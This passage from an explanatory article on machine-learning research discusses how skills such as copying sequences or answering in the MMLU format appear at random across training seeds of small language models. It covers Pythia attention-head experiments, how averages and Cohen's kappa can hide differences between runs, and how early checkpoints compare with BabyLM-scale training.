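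Training many models from scratch for MMLU would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and replaced parts of its last layers with random weights. They then trained 80 of these versions on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the right format, and the others scored 25% or more. With over 20% MMLU, all the runs scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did so with only 10%. Luck, model size and training on the format therefore all affect whether a model seems able to take the test.

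None of these experiments tests zero-shot ability in the strict sense, because the models were trained on addition, on forming questions or on MMLU itself. But they show that training with identical settings can produce some models that have a skill and others that lack it.

### How an average hides the two groups

Suppose researchers train ten models at each of five sizes and give them a test with two options per question. Each model either has the skill and scores 95%, or lacks it and scores 50%. These numbers are invented.

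| Parameters | Runs with the skill | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 million | 1 of 10 | 54.5% | 50% |
| 40 million | 3 of 10 | 63.5% | 50% |
| 80 million | 6 of 10 | 77% | 95% |
| 160 million | 9 of 10 | 90.5% | 95% |

No model scores near 63.5% or 77%, so the smooth rise in the average does not mean that each model gets a little better. The median jumps between 40 million and 80 million parameters. Researchers who trained only one model per size would also see a jump, but the model size at which it appeared would depend on luck.

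One failure is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small. If a fraction q of runs acquire a skill, the chance that n runs all fail is:

chance of n failures = (1 − q)^n

At 40 million parameters in the example, q is 0.3. A single run fails 70% of the time, and three runs all fail 34% of the time. Nine runs bring the chance that every run misses the skill below 5%. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

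A successful run is more informative than a failed one, provided that the test is large enough to rule out lucky guessing. It shows that a model of that size can learn the skill from that text, but not that the next run will succeed or that the method used is better than another. If a skill appears in only 5% of runs, a team that trains the model 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

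### Sudden gains and attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looked for the same randomness in models trained on ordinary text, using all ten seeds of the five smaller Pythia sizes. It tested the models on four tasks, with one main prompt for each. The tasks were copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something. In the last task, if Mary and John are together and John gives something away, the model should name Mary.

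All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the numbers. At smaller sizes, only some runs did. When they learned it also varied widely between runs, although larger models usually learned it earlier. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6.

The researchers compared the checkpoints just before and just after each gain. Some attention heads had changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on a few relevant tokens. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should come next, much as in an induction head. When the researchers put the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint without changing its weights, the checkpoint recovered most of the gain. This is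 strong evidence that the missing attention patterns had been limiting the model, since the rest of the network could already use them.

Experiments with artificial data suggest why finding these patterns takes luck. In one experiment, a model had to work out which of 16 positions determined each output. It learned most easily when the output depended on very few positions or nearly all of them, and had the most trouble when the output depended on about half. There are 16 ways to choose one position from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 positions, models almost always failed except in the simplest cases. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right positions, it learned almost at once.

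Adding attention heads also helped. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a less technical account of the same work, compares heads to lottery tickets because each one might find the right pattern. By this explanation, a larger model is more likely to acquire a skill because it has more chances, though a small model may occasionally acquire it by chance. The same account notes that Pythia runs of the same size reached similar training losses but had different abilities. If loss determines a model's abilities, as Du and colleagues argue, it does so only on average for skills like these.

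The Pythia experiment probably makes the gains look more sudden than they are, because each task used a single main prompt. When the researchers tried several copying prompts, the same model learned them at different points in training, and only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter runs learned them all. A score based on hundreds of prompts would therefore rise more gradually, even within one run.

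### Why ordinary test scores look stable

The Pythia seeds differ much less on ordinary benchmarks. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy was unusually far from the average for their model size, and found only two among the 50. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

Similar scores can still hide different answers. To measure how often two runs chose the same option, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

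kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On ARC-Easy and SciQ, another set of science questions, kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, the two runs gave the same answer to about 63% of questions, although their scores were nearly the same.

One would expect this if a broad benchmark draws on many separate skills. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of acquiring any given skill. On a test of one skill, results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. On a test that draws equally on 100 independent skills, the standard deviation is less than 5 points, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Real skills aren't independent, so the cancellation will be weaker, but scores on the broad test should still vary less.

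One seed may be enough for a rough BLiMP average but not for a claim about a single grammatical rule or a narrow test such as Entity Tracking. On Entity Tracking, one of Brasoveanu and colleagues' three seeds scored far above the other two. If they had run only that seed, they might have concluded that their model could track objects.

### Early checkpoints as small-data models

Most of the models in these studies had processed hundreds of billions of tokens by the end of training, far more than any BabyLM entry. Their early checkpoints look like a convenient substitute for models trained on little text. Ten passes over BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus come to about 195 million tokens. Pythia reaches that count after 93 steps and has checkpoints at steps 64 and 128.

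Those checkpoints probably understate what a model can learn from that much text. In the standard Pythia recipe, the learning rate rises until step 1,430, whereas a model meant to train on 195 million tokens would complete its whole schedule within them. Pythia models also process very little repeated text early in training, while a BabyLM model processes the same sentences repeatedly.

After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, which is more than the 1.6 billion tokens that BabyLM's larger GPT-BERT baseline processes in total. A gain that looks sudden between two Pythia checkpoints could therefore be gradual over a BabyLM training run.

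The runs by Aoyama and colleagues are a closer match, with 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, but the researchers tested only for induction heads and used at most three seeds. A better study would train models from many seeds on a small general corpus, save checkpoints often and test several zero-shot skills separately. A hundred runs of a 100-million-parameter model, each on 200 million tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, less than Muckatira and colleagues used for their largest model.
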